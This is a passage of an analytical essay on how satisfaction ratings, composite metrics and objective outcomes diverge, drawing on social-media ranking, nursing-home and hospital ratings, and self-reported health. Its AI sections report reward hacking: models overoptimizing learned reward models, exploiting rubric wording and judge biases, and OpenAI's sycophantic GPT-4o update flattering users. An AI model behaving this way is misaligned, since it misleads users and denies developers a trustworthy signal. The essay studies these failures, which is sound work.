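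This simulation had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The simulation also used people's real answers, which a platform would have to predict, so the benefits and the side effect would probably both be weaker in practice. The participants were younger and leaned more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only two weeks.

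In a more recent study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), people could describe what they wanted more fully by setting how much weight their own X feeds gave to values such as caring, achievement and novelty. An AI model labelled the values in each post. The resulting rankings were almost uncorrelated with the engagement rankings (an average rank correlation of 0.06). People could tell the feed built to their settings from the engagement feed without labels, though less easily when they had adjusted many values at once. The experiments don't show whether people would be happier with the new feed after a month.

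### Does a better feed keep people coming back?

A platform that gives up engagement needs some reason to think the loss is worth it, and most companies look at retention, or whether people keep returning. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement does increase retention. When researchers gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Dropping ranking altogether can also make quality worse. The chronological feeds showed 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram, because the normal ranking had been filtering some of them out.

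Adding quality measures to the ranking often reduces use at first and increases it later. The table lists the public examples that Cunningham and colleagues collected, all from the companies' own accounts or internal documents.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to a ranking based on clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
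| Facebook removes many quality measures for some users | About 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Less activity overall after two years |

The workshop's participants said that platforms typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube would have stopped demoting tabloid videos if it had decided after three weeks, and Facebook would have concluded after a month that its quality measures were a burden. Longer experiments are expensive, and the weights that maximise long-term retention are hard to estimate even with good data.

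Evidence that surveys improve retention is weaker. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, but others did not. The results depended on the wording and how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this point.

Retention is also only a proxy for benefit. Changes to ranking seldom move people's overall satisfaction with a platform enough to measure, and they typically move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect an effect of 0.01. An average can hide concentrated harm, since an average change of 1% might be a 10% change for one user in ten and no change for the rest. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most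 viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

### What companies say they measure now

A company that says it aims for user value might use a measure of that value to set a goal for the whole business, to judge a team's work over six months, to decide whether to launch a change, or as one term in the ranking score. Companies rarely specify which in their public statements.

YouTube's most recent explanation came in September 2026, when Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, described the goal as long-term user value. YouTube judges this by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026). Beaupré said that no metric was a good indicator of value on its own, and gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. The weight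 given to each metric also varies by person, moment and device. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a dislike may matter more on a phone, where disliking takes less effort.

This sounds like a sensible response to the problems of clicks and watch time, but nobody outside the company can check it. PPC Land, a trade publication, points out that Beaupré gave no supporting data and that the interviewer was a YouTube employee. Variable weights also make the system harder to audit, because a finding about one person's television is weak evidence about another person's phone.

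YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, went further in a 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz and suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "audience", since viewers choose what to watch. But they choose from a list that YouTube has already ordered. The Twitter audit is a reason to doubt his argument, because people spent more time on a feed even though they said they wanted its political tweets less.

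X, formerly Twitter, has stated a goal of "unregretted" user time. This is a better aim than time alone, and it would exclude the late-night videos that the YouTube engineer wished he had skipped. But a user who believes a false rumour on X is unlikely to regret reading it. PPC Land reports that X published its recommendation code in January 2026 but removed the weights. As the example of the invented photo and political argument showed, the same predictions can rank either post first depending on the weights, so people can't tell from the code alone whether X is pursuing its stated goal.

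Meta still uses "worth your time" surveys and says it combines predicted survey answers with its other predictions into a relevance score for each post. Its engineers have also said that surveys help determine how much each action counts in the News Feed (Facebook, 2021), so people's answers can affect the ranking in two ways. Much of the detailed evidence on how Meta's changes worked comes from documents that employees leaked, since the company published few of the results.

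In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI said that it judged ChatGPT more by whether people got what they came for than by how long they stayed. Success is easier to define for an assistant than for a feed, since most people arrive with a request. A long conversation can also mean that the assistant keeps failing, much as the extra queries on Bing meant that the search engine was failing.

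If OpenAI judges whether people got what they came for by their own reports or by signs of satisfaction in the conversation, its measure will have the same weakness as the METR programmers' estimates and the ratings from Bodhwani and colleagues' panel. To test the claim, outside researchers could check results independently, such as whether the code ran or the refund arrived, and compare users with people who did the same tasks without ChatGPT.

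## What happens when the checks are combined and rewarded?

A company that checks its satisfaction ratings against finished tasks, refunds and later regret soon has several measures that conflict. The usual solution is to combine them into a composite metric, a weighted sum of the measures, much as platforms do when they rank posts. Organisations then attach consequences to the score, such as paying hospitals by it, publishing it as a star rating or training an AI model to raise it.

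Combining measures helps because one trick seldom raises them all. A flattering tone makes customers happier but does not get their refunds paid. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI models earn high training scores without doing what the developer wanted, similarly argues that when a goal is complicated, several detailed signals leave fewer shallow ways to raise the score than a single number does. But even one remaining loophole can spoil the score if exploiting it is easier than making real improvements.

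### How a heavier weight can backfire

Suppose a team building an AI assistant can polish the assistant's style, repair faults that stop users from finishing their tasks, or train the assistant on the exact tasks in the company's success test, which raises the test score without helping anyone. The table uses invented numbers to show what one unit of effort adds in each case.

| Effort spent on | Satisfaction | Success score | Total with equal weights | Total with success weighted 2.5 times |
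|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styling | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Real repair | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Training on the measured tasks only | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the team can choose only between styling and repair, giving success more weight is a sound remedy. With equal weights, styling scores 3 and repair scores 1.5. They tie when success weighs 2.5 times as much, and repair wins at any higher weight. But training on the measured tasks scores highest with equal weights and with a heavier weight on success. Its lead grows with that weight, because each extra point adds 4 to its total and only 1 to repair's.

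The company could instead judge each version by the lower of its two scores, so that a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on the other. Styling alone and test training alone would then both score 0, and repair would score 0.5. But a team could still do well by combining styling and test training. If it put four-sevenths of its effort into styling and the rest into test training, it would score about 1.7 on both measures without helping any users. The best mix of repair and styling would score about 0.9.

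### When economists recommend a fixed wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a general version of this problem, in which an employer can measure only part of what a worker does. In one of their examples, a school can test pupils' basic skills but not their curiosity or creative thinking. Paying teachers by test scores makes them work harder on basic skills, and it also draws their time away from everything else. When one task is measurable and the other is not, the best payment for each unit of measured performance is, in words:

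payment = (value of extra measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces) ÷ (1 + an allowance for risk)

The allowance for risk grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of unpredictable pay. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth £10 and an hour of open discussion is worth £12. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of discussion, its net value is £4, so the school should pay something for test results but far less than £10. If it displaces a full hour, its net value is −£2 and the school should pay nothing for test results, however accurate the test. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, the payment should be higher.

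Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a homeowner should pay a builder a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time, if courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure. Any bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. The proof assumes that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide it between tasks.

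Workers can also manipulate the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave pupils answers to questions on the state's basic skills test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. In their model, an employer who expects manipulation should weaken the reward until the effort wasted on it balances the real work that the reward encourages.

### Star ratings for American nursing homes

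In 2007 a US senator asked why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, responded by rating nursing homes from one to five stars. The rating combines inspections by independent officials with staffing levels and measures of residents' health, such as how many have had a serious fall. At first the homes reported their own staffing levels and most of the health figures.

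*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) explains that CMS started from a nursing home's inspection rating, added a star for each self-reported part that got five stars, and subtracted a star for each that got only one. An average home with three stars from the inspectors could therefore reach five stars through its self-reported scores. In California, five-star homes made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, compared with $10.44 for three-star homes.

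Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40% to 60%. The share with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%, while inspection ratings stayed the same. But CMS awards inspection stars on a curve within each state, so the share of homes at each star level would have changed little even if every home had improved.

Han and colleagues' analysis of 1,219 Californian homes is more convincing. Self-reported stars correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with inspection stars in the same year and slightly negatively with the next year's, although real improvements should have shown up in later inspections. Homes with the same inspection rating also had similar complaint records, however many stars they had added through self-reporting. Homes that stood to earn the most from extra stars were more likely to gain them. Still,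 the researchers' model identified only about 6% of the suspected homes as likely to have inflated their ratings. The correlation may also be low partly because inspections and health measures cover different things.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, checked nursing homes' own reports of falls against Medicare hospital claims from 2011 to 2015. They counted residents' falls that led to a hospital stay for a serious injury and a return to the same home, which should therefore have known about the fall. Homes reported only 57.5% of these 150,828 falls. Reporting was lower for nonwhite residents (46.4%) than for white residents (59.0%). Homes' published fall rates had a correlation of just 0.22 with the rates calculated from claims.

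Some homes may have reported a fall but misjudged the injury, since they fill in the form before the hospital makes its diagnosis. But homes were far more thorough about falls for which nobody could hold them responsible. When the form asked about falls in the month before a resident moved in, they recorded 94.3% of them.

Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, compared nursing homes that reported fewer than half of their serious falls with homes that reported more than 80%. The first group averaged more stars for quality (3.69 against 3.52), the part of the rating that the omissions affected, but fewer for inspections (2.69 against 2.84) and staffing. The differences are small, and residents of both groups went to hospital after falls about equally often.

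A later federal audit found the same problem. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, by the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG), covered falls between July 2022 and June 2023. Homes did not report nearly 18,400 of them, according to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) from LTCCC, an advocacy group for residents. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls, so a family that chose a home for its low rate may have chosen one that kept poor records. CMS accepted the auditors' recommendations but has not yet carried them out.

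CMS has done more about staffing. Since April 2018 it has used homes' daily payroll records in the ratings instead of the homes' unverified statements, Healthcare Finance News reports. KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* reports that the records showed large weekend shortfalls and that the earlier star ratings had exaggerated staffing. In July 2018 CMS gave 1,387 of 15,616 homes one star for staffing because they had too few registered nurses on duty or could not prove they had enough, according to KFF Health News.

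Payroll records are harder to fake than a summary, but the homes still submit them, and a home can get a good staffing rating without staffing every day properly. HHS OIG pointed out that the rating used quarterly averages, which hid understaffed days. In 2018, 7% of homes reported at least 30 days of staffing below a federal requirement. CMS added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating in July 2022, according to its *Five-Star Quality Rating System*.

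### Paying hospitals for patients' answers

Hospitals have a more direct incentive to raise satisfaction. According to Trinh and colleagues, Medicare began adjusting hospital payments for performance in 2013, and by 2018 patients' survey answers made up 25% of the score, the same share as each of safety, clinical care and cost. Because the four weights are equal, a hospital that gained 20 points for patients' experience and lost 20 for safety would keep the same total.

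Survey scores have risen in every category since Medicare first published them in 2008. Trinh and colleagues note that patients may be more satisfied, or hospitals may have become better at managing what the survey asks about. We cannot tell which from the scores alone.

The questions that caused the most concern asked patients how often staff had controlled their pain and done everything they could to help with it. A doctor could raise the scores by prescribing more opioids, and Trinh and colleagues say that efforts to satisfy patients in this way contributed to the opioid epidemic. Medicare stopped counting the pain questions towards payment from the 2018 programme year, and dropped pain from the survey for patients discharged from October 2019. It acted more on doctors' worries than on firm evidence that the questions had changed prescribing.

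Removing the pain questions ended any pressure they had created, but hospitals also lost a routine way of learning that they had left patients in pain. Medicare could have kept asking the questions without tying payment to the answers, and it briefly did so with reworded versions. The rest of the survey still matters to hospitals because CMS publishes star ratings for eleven of its measures, plus a summary star (*Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings*, CMS, 2026).

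### Training AI on a learned score

A hospital can respond to its score only as fast as its staff change their habits, but an AI model in training may be adjusted thousands of times, each time to raise its score. That score usually comes from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences so that they don't have to judge every answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models on its choices. They then optimised an assistant against the score from one of these models while tracking the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

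They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the assistant writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the assistant itself. Let *d* stand for how far the assistant's behaviour has moved from where it started (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), and let α and β be constants that depend on the reward model. The gain in gold score followed these formulas closely:

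- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 2 when *d* = 2 and disappears at *d* = 4, although the learned score is still rising. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

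Ordinary noise in the learned score can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under the bell-curve assumptions described at the start, selecting for a higher learned score still brings some benefit. The fall means that strong optimisation reaches answers the reward model badly overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes such answers as repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style.

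Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons held up better, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The study used GPT-3 models, and its gold score imitated what people prefer, not what helps them. If people also prefer some answers that don't help them, real benefit could start to fall before the gold score does. The rise and fall appears fairly general. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have also found it in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

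One response is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using only the lowest. If one model scores an answer too highly by chance, the others are unlikely to do the same. But models trained on similar comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, so if the raters favoured long answers, every model will score long answers higher. In its summary of the research, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that these ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

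Developers have since moved towards many separate rewards, but similar problems remain. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on mathematical reasoning in which the combined reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. The increase came from rewards for format and length, which are easier to earn. The researchers argue that a fixed weighted sum can cause this even when each reward is valid, because very different combinations of strengths can produce the same total.

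Marking answers against a rubric, a list of specific criteria, has a similar weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites studies in which models learned to satisfy the wording of the criteria while their answers got worse overall, or learned to exploit the preferences of the AI judge marking them.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A composite reward made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic at a time when 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The change came with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

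OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

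Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. The company chose to release the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' impressions.

The numbers were less independent than they appeared. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The company had just begun training on the same thumbs data, so a rise in approval was almost guaranteed and was weak evidence that the model had improved. Only the testers applied a standard that the training had not used.

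OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the evening of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It called the release the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy, to try updates with volunteers first, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. The account is unusually frank, but it is the company's own and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes.

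### What the defences cost

An organisation can keep a good measure out of the score and use it only for audits. Hospital claims were used this way for falls, and Gao and colleagues used the gold score this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking a trained model against human judgements that played no part in training. With this approach, the organisation pays for evidence that it doesn't use to reward anyone, and the results can be slow to arrive. The falls in the federal audit were more than two years old when the results appeared.

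An audit also becomes less useful as it is used. If a company has 20 equally good versions of a product and releases whichever scores best on a slightly noisy audit, the winner's score will overstate its quality by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Picking winners this way makes the audit another target, so it is safer to use it to decide whether the main score still works.

Changing the measures makes them harder for a model to memorise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the marking scheme keeps changing. This should help against tricks aimed at particular criteria, but not against a fault that all the criteria share, such as an AI judge's bias towards confident prose. Frequent changes also make scores hard to compare over time.

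CMS raises the thresholds for its quality stars every six months by half the recent rate of improvement, according to LeadingAge, a trade association. Plante Moran's *CMS updates five-star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) warns that a home can lose stars even if its care has not got worse. If part of the average improvement came from unreported falls, the homes that report honestly are penalised.

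Measures such as payroll records and hospital claims are hard to falsify by simple misreporting, but they usually cover less. Claims, for example, include only the falls that led to a hospital visit. These measures can also create worse incentives than the ones they replace. If CMS rated nursing homes on fall-related hospital admissions, a home would gain by keeping an injured resident out of hospital. Mixing sources lowers this risk. Since January 2026, CMS has measured antipsychotic use from claims as well as homes' own reports, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*.

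Delayed outcomes are hard to fake with a good first impression, as Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment showed. But an organisation needs a larger sample to detect a difference in them, and the results may arrive too late to use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, roughly one every ten weeks, so a measure of how users were doing six months after one update would have arrived after two more had been released.

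The organisation can also weaken the reward, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. Both prevent the worst of the decline, but a developer that stops before the gold score peaks gives up real improvement, and it can't tell when the peak comes without a trustworthy audit.

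## Which should be believed when reports and outcomes disagree?

When users praise a product but a trustworthy audit shows poor results, the company has to decide which to believe based on what the disagreement is about. General rules, such as trusting outcomes because people fool themselves or trusting people because they know their own lives, both fail in well-documented cases.

### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

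The economist Amartya Sen (2002), in *Health*, an editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, warned that people's reports of their own illnesses can be "extremely misleading". In his main example, Kerala had India's highest literacy and longest lives, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had poor schools, poor medical care and shorter lives, and reported the least illness. Sen's explanation, quoted in *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017), is that people with little education or access to doctors often don't recognise a treatable illness and take it for a normal part of life. He added that Americans reported even higher rates than Keralites for the same illnesses, so judging health care by reported illness would rank Bihar first of the three and the United States last.

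Reported illness and life expectancy may conflict less than they seem to. Prinja, Jeet and Kumar (2012), in *Validity of self-reported morbidity*, note that Kerala, where life expectancy was about 74, has many more people with chronic diseases, while infections are still a major problem in Bihar. Someone with diabetes can truthfully report an illness in every survey for 20 years, whereas a fever lasts a week. A later national survey again put Kerala highest and Bihar well down the list, at 9.9%, and Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people* links Kerala's rate to its ageing population. People in Kerala may live longer and also have more illness at any given time.

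Surveys of individuals also seem to contradict Sen. Srinivasan and colleagues describe research by Subramanian and colleagues in which the odds of reporting a recent sickness were about 2.5 times as high for Indians with no education as for those with post-secondary education. If poor people failed to notice their illnesses, we might expect the opposite. But reports can point in the right direction within a state and still mislead when we compare states, as these invented figures illustrate.

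| | Ill | Share of ill people who say so | Report an illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state: people without education | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Same state: educated people | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| State with few doctors | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| State with many doctors | 20% | 90% | 18% |

In the first two rows, the reports correctly show the less educated as sicker but understate the gap. In the last two, they show the healthier state as sicker.

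The best evidence on underreporting comes from testing the people who gave the reports. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) used a survey of people aged 45 to 85 in four states, including Kerala but not Bihar. Interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure or chronic lung disease, then measured their blood pressure and how fast they could breathe out. People greatly underreported both conditions. A researcher who used their answers to estimate how either disease affects an outcome such as earnings would miss more than 80% of the true effect.

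Many of these people probably answered truthfully, since high blood pressure often has no symptoms and nobody had measured theirs. The problem occurs in rich countries too. Onur and Velamuri cite an English study in which the same kind of error hid 68% of the effect of high blood pressure. So Sen was right that reports can miss a great deal of disease, even if this explains only part of the difference between Kerala and Bihar.

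### Getting used to a bad situation

Someone can also know all the relevant facts and still give a misleadingly favourable report, because they have adjusted their preferences to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses these adaptive preferences and is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen has applied the idea to lasting poverty, in which people may learn to be content with very little because hoping for more is painful.

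Telling people about an illness can correct a report based on ignorance, but it may not change one based on an adaptive preference. Suppose a nursing home resident has had rushed care for years and no longer expects anyone to stop and talk. She may know that other homes are better and still rate hers highly.

Dismissing every contented person in a bad situation would be wrong, though. A runner who loses a leg and takes up swimming has adjusted sensibly, and officials who could call any satisfied person deluded could ignore anyone's views. A fairer test is whether people keep their preference after experiencing the alternative. In the Facebook experiment, which came close to this test, users valued the site less after four weeks without it.

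Researchers can partly correct for low expectations with vignettes, which are short descriptions of other people's health. Suppose two people call their own health "good" and then rate the health of a man described as getting breathless on the stairs. If one calls his health "good" and the other "poor", their ratings of their own health don't mean the same thing, and a statistical model can adjust for the difference. Vignettes can't correct for a disease that the person hasn't noticed.

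### What only the person can report

For some conditions, the patient's report is the best evidence available. Sen himself made this point in a 1992 lecture, which Srinivasan and colleagues quote. A headache or nausea is part of the illness and not just a sign of it, so a normal scan doesn't rule out a headache.

Bodily measurements are a poor substitute for asking people how they feel. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, a study that put people at a simulated height, found no correlation between reported fear and physical responses. It also cites an experiment in which people walking down a dimly lit path reported no more fear than people on a well-lit one, although their heart rate rose by 17%. They may have been afraid without admitting it, or just alert, and we can't tell which from their heart rate.

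Reports can also contain information that doctors lack. Prinja and colleagues say that almost 100 studies have linked people's ratings of their own health to their risk of death. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* notes that the ratings improve the prediction of death in most such studies, and suggests that they may reflect early symptoms of undiagnosed diseases.

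Objective measures can also be badly misleading when they are proxies. After a heart attack, many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs would improve survival. The researchers chose patients in whom the drugs did suppress the beats, then randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991).

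The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) improved the proxy, arrhythmia, but more than doubled the death rate. Earlier records covering more than 3,000 patients had given no indication of this danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). Asking patients wouldn't have revealed it either, because fainting and chest pain were equally common in the drug and placebo groups. Only comparing deaths in the two groups did. CAST is therefore a reason to distrust proxies, however precisely they are measured, but it doesn't show that patients' reports are more reliable.

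Reports and objective conditions can also agree, as Oswald and Wu (2009) found when they compared American states. They used a health survey in which 1.3 million people rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 4, and adjusted for income, age, education and other personal characteristics to estimate how satisfied similar people were in each state. They compared these estimates with an earlier ranking of states that didn't use reported satisfaction. The ranking combined conditions such as sunshine, commuting time, violent crime and air quality, each weighted by its effect on wages and house prices. The two measures had a correlation of 0.6.

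The ranking used data from 1990, while the survey ran from 2005 to 2008. It was based on the assumption that people move to places they like and drive up prices there, so it relied on people's choices, though not on their answers. The comparison was across places, so it doesn't show that an individual's score is accurate.

Averaging over thousands of people removes differences in how individuals use the scale, but not errors that a whole population shares. Most Americans understand a question about life satisfaction in much the same way, so average answers can reveal differences between states. A larger survey in Bihar, where few people saw a doctor, would have given a more precise estimate but left the shared error in place.

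### Why two sound measures can correlate weakly

Two measures of the same thing can also disagree because both contain random error. The reliability of a measure is roughly how well people's scores correlate if they take the same test twice. Trafimow (2016), in *The attenuation of correlation coefficients*, explains how it limits any correlation that researchers can observe, a result he credits to Charles Spearman in 1904:

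observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If satisfaction and benefit have a true correlation of 0.6, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, the observed correlation will be about 0.35. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed one would be only 0.59. A single question about life satisfaction may not be much more reliable than the 0.5 assumed here, since Oswald and Wu cite research in which people's answers two weeks apart had a correlation of about 0.6.

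If researchers average four ratings from each person and the errors are independent, reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.35 to 0.45.

Unreliability is often a problem for the behavioural measure rather than the report. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, note that questionnaires and laboratory tasks meant to measure the same trait, such as self-control, empathy or willingness to take risks, had average correlations of only 0 to 0.20. Psychologists designed many of these tasks to affect everyone in the same way. In the Stroop task, for example, nearly everybody is slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. This makes the effect easy to demonstrate but leaves little difference between people to measure:

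reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

If both variances are 1, reliability is 0.5. If the task reduces the variance between people to 0.25, reliability falls to 0.2.

Dang and colleagues' second explanation is that the two methods measure different things. A task shows what people can do when they try hard, while on a questionnaire they report what they usually do. They cite a study in which narcissistic and manipulative people did no worse than others on reliable tests of empathy but described themselves as less empathetic. Both results can be right if these people can understand others' feelings but seldom bother to.

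Psychologists disagree about whether to prefer questionnaires or behavioural tasks. In a study of students at low-income French schools, questionnaires predicted school outcomes better than a behavioural task did. Friedman and Banich (2019) argue in *Questionnaires and task-based measures assess different aspects of self-regulation* that researchers need both.

A reliable report can still be wrong. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* tested whether people know how well they monitor their own thinking. The questionnaire was consistent, with a reliability of 0.86, but people who said they monitored themselves well tended to do worse when researchers measured their monitoring.

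Random error can't explain results like that one. It weakens correlations but doesn't reverse them except by chance, and it doesn't shift a group's average in one direction. It could explain a weak correlation between satisfaction and task success in a software test, but not why METR's programmers on average thought they were faster when they were slower, or why the people in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment who wrote better briefs rated the AI lower.

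### What counts as being better off

Some disagreements would remain even if every measurement were perfect, because people disagree about what makes someone better off. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about this.

| Theory | What makes someone better off | What a satisfaction rating can show |
|---|---|---|
| Felt experience | More pleasant and less painful experience over their life | How they felt, if they remember it accurately |
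| Satisfied informed desires | Getting what they would want if they knew the facts | Whether they think they got what they wanted |
| Objective goods | Things such as health, knowledge and friendship, even if they don't want them | Their enjoyment, which is only one good among several |

The three theories agree about most cases; untreated pain, for example, is bad according to all of them. But they disagree about the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who adopted a conspiracy theory and rated the conversations highly. If only felt experience matters, these users were better off for as long as the belief pleased them and did them no harm. If informed desires matter, they probably weren't, because few people want to be deceived. If knowledge and friendship are goods in themselves, these users were worse off even before any of them regretted it.

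In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argues that a life goes well for someone when they are satisfied with it, provided that the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Anyone who wants to overrule a person's judgement therefore has to show that the person lacked important facts, or that manipulation or oppression shaped the judgement. This allows overruling the conspiracy theorists and at least some adaptive preferences, but not most ordinary judgements.

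Daniel Haybron argues in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008) that people can be wrong even about their own feelings, as when someone has been tense for so long that they no longer notice. Their satisfaction with life also depends on the perspective they take. A person who thinks of the accident that nearly killed her may be satisfied with her life even when it is going badly by her own standards.

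Sumner's and Haybron's concerns need different remedies. Someone who lacks a fact needs to learn it before rating again. Telling a tense person more about the world won't help, but asking how she feels several times a day for a week might reveal feelings that a single question about her life in general would miss.

### Six questions, in order

The following questions are in this order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

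1. What claim is at stake? "Users like the assistant" and "the assistant improves users' health" need different evidence, and many apparent conflicts disappear once somebody states which one they mean.
2. Does the report concern a feeling or a cause? People are usually the best judges of whether they feel better, but not of why.
3. Which measure could the product or its maker influence? That measure deserves less weight, whether it is a rating or a success test.
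4. How reliable is each measure? A weak correlation between two noisy measures is poor evidence that either is wrong.
5. What period does each measure cover? An evening's comfort and a year's loneliness can both be real.
6. Who bears the cost of a mistake? When the evidence remains uncertain, caution makes sense if the chance of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of being careful.

Suppose a patient has severe abdominal pain but all her tests are normal. Her doctor should believe that she is in pain, since no test measures it better than she can, and can treat the pain without knowing its cause. If she believes a particular disease is causing it, the tests should carry more weight on that question, though they don't settle it. If 20% of patients like her have the disease, and the test detects 80% of cases and never gives a false alarm, she still has about a 5% chance of having it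 after a normal result. If missing the disease would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary second appointment, a second appointment is worthwhile, because the chance only needs to be above about 2%.

If she later says that a treatment cured her, that is also a claim about a cause. Her pain may have eased on its own, or because a doctor finally took her seriously, much as insurance alone seems to have made people in Oregon feel healthier. Her relief is still real, but her report is weak evidence that other patients should have the treatment.

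The person in Schneiders and colleagues' study who wanted a metal fence could judge whether ChatGPT's advice to obey the council and put up a timber one was clear, and whether the fence was worth an argument. But even if they were pleased with the advice, their approval would be no evidence of whether the law required timber. Since experts' judgements have weaknesses too, the planning rules themselves are a better check than a lawyer's overall impression of the answer. The rules also stay the same when a developer trains an assistant to earn better ratings.

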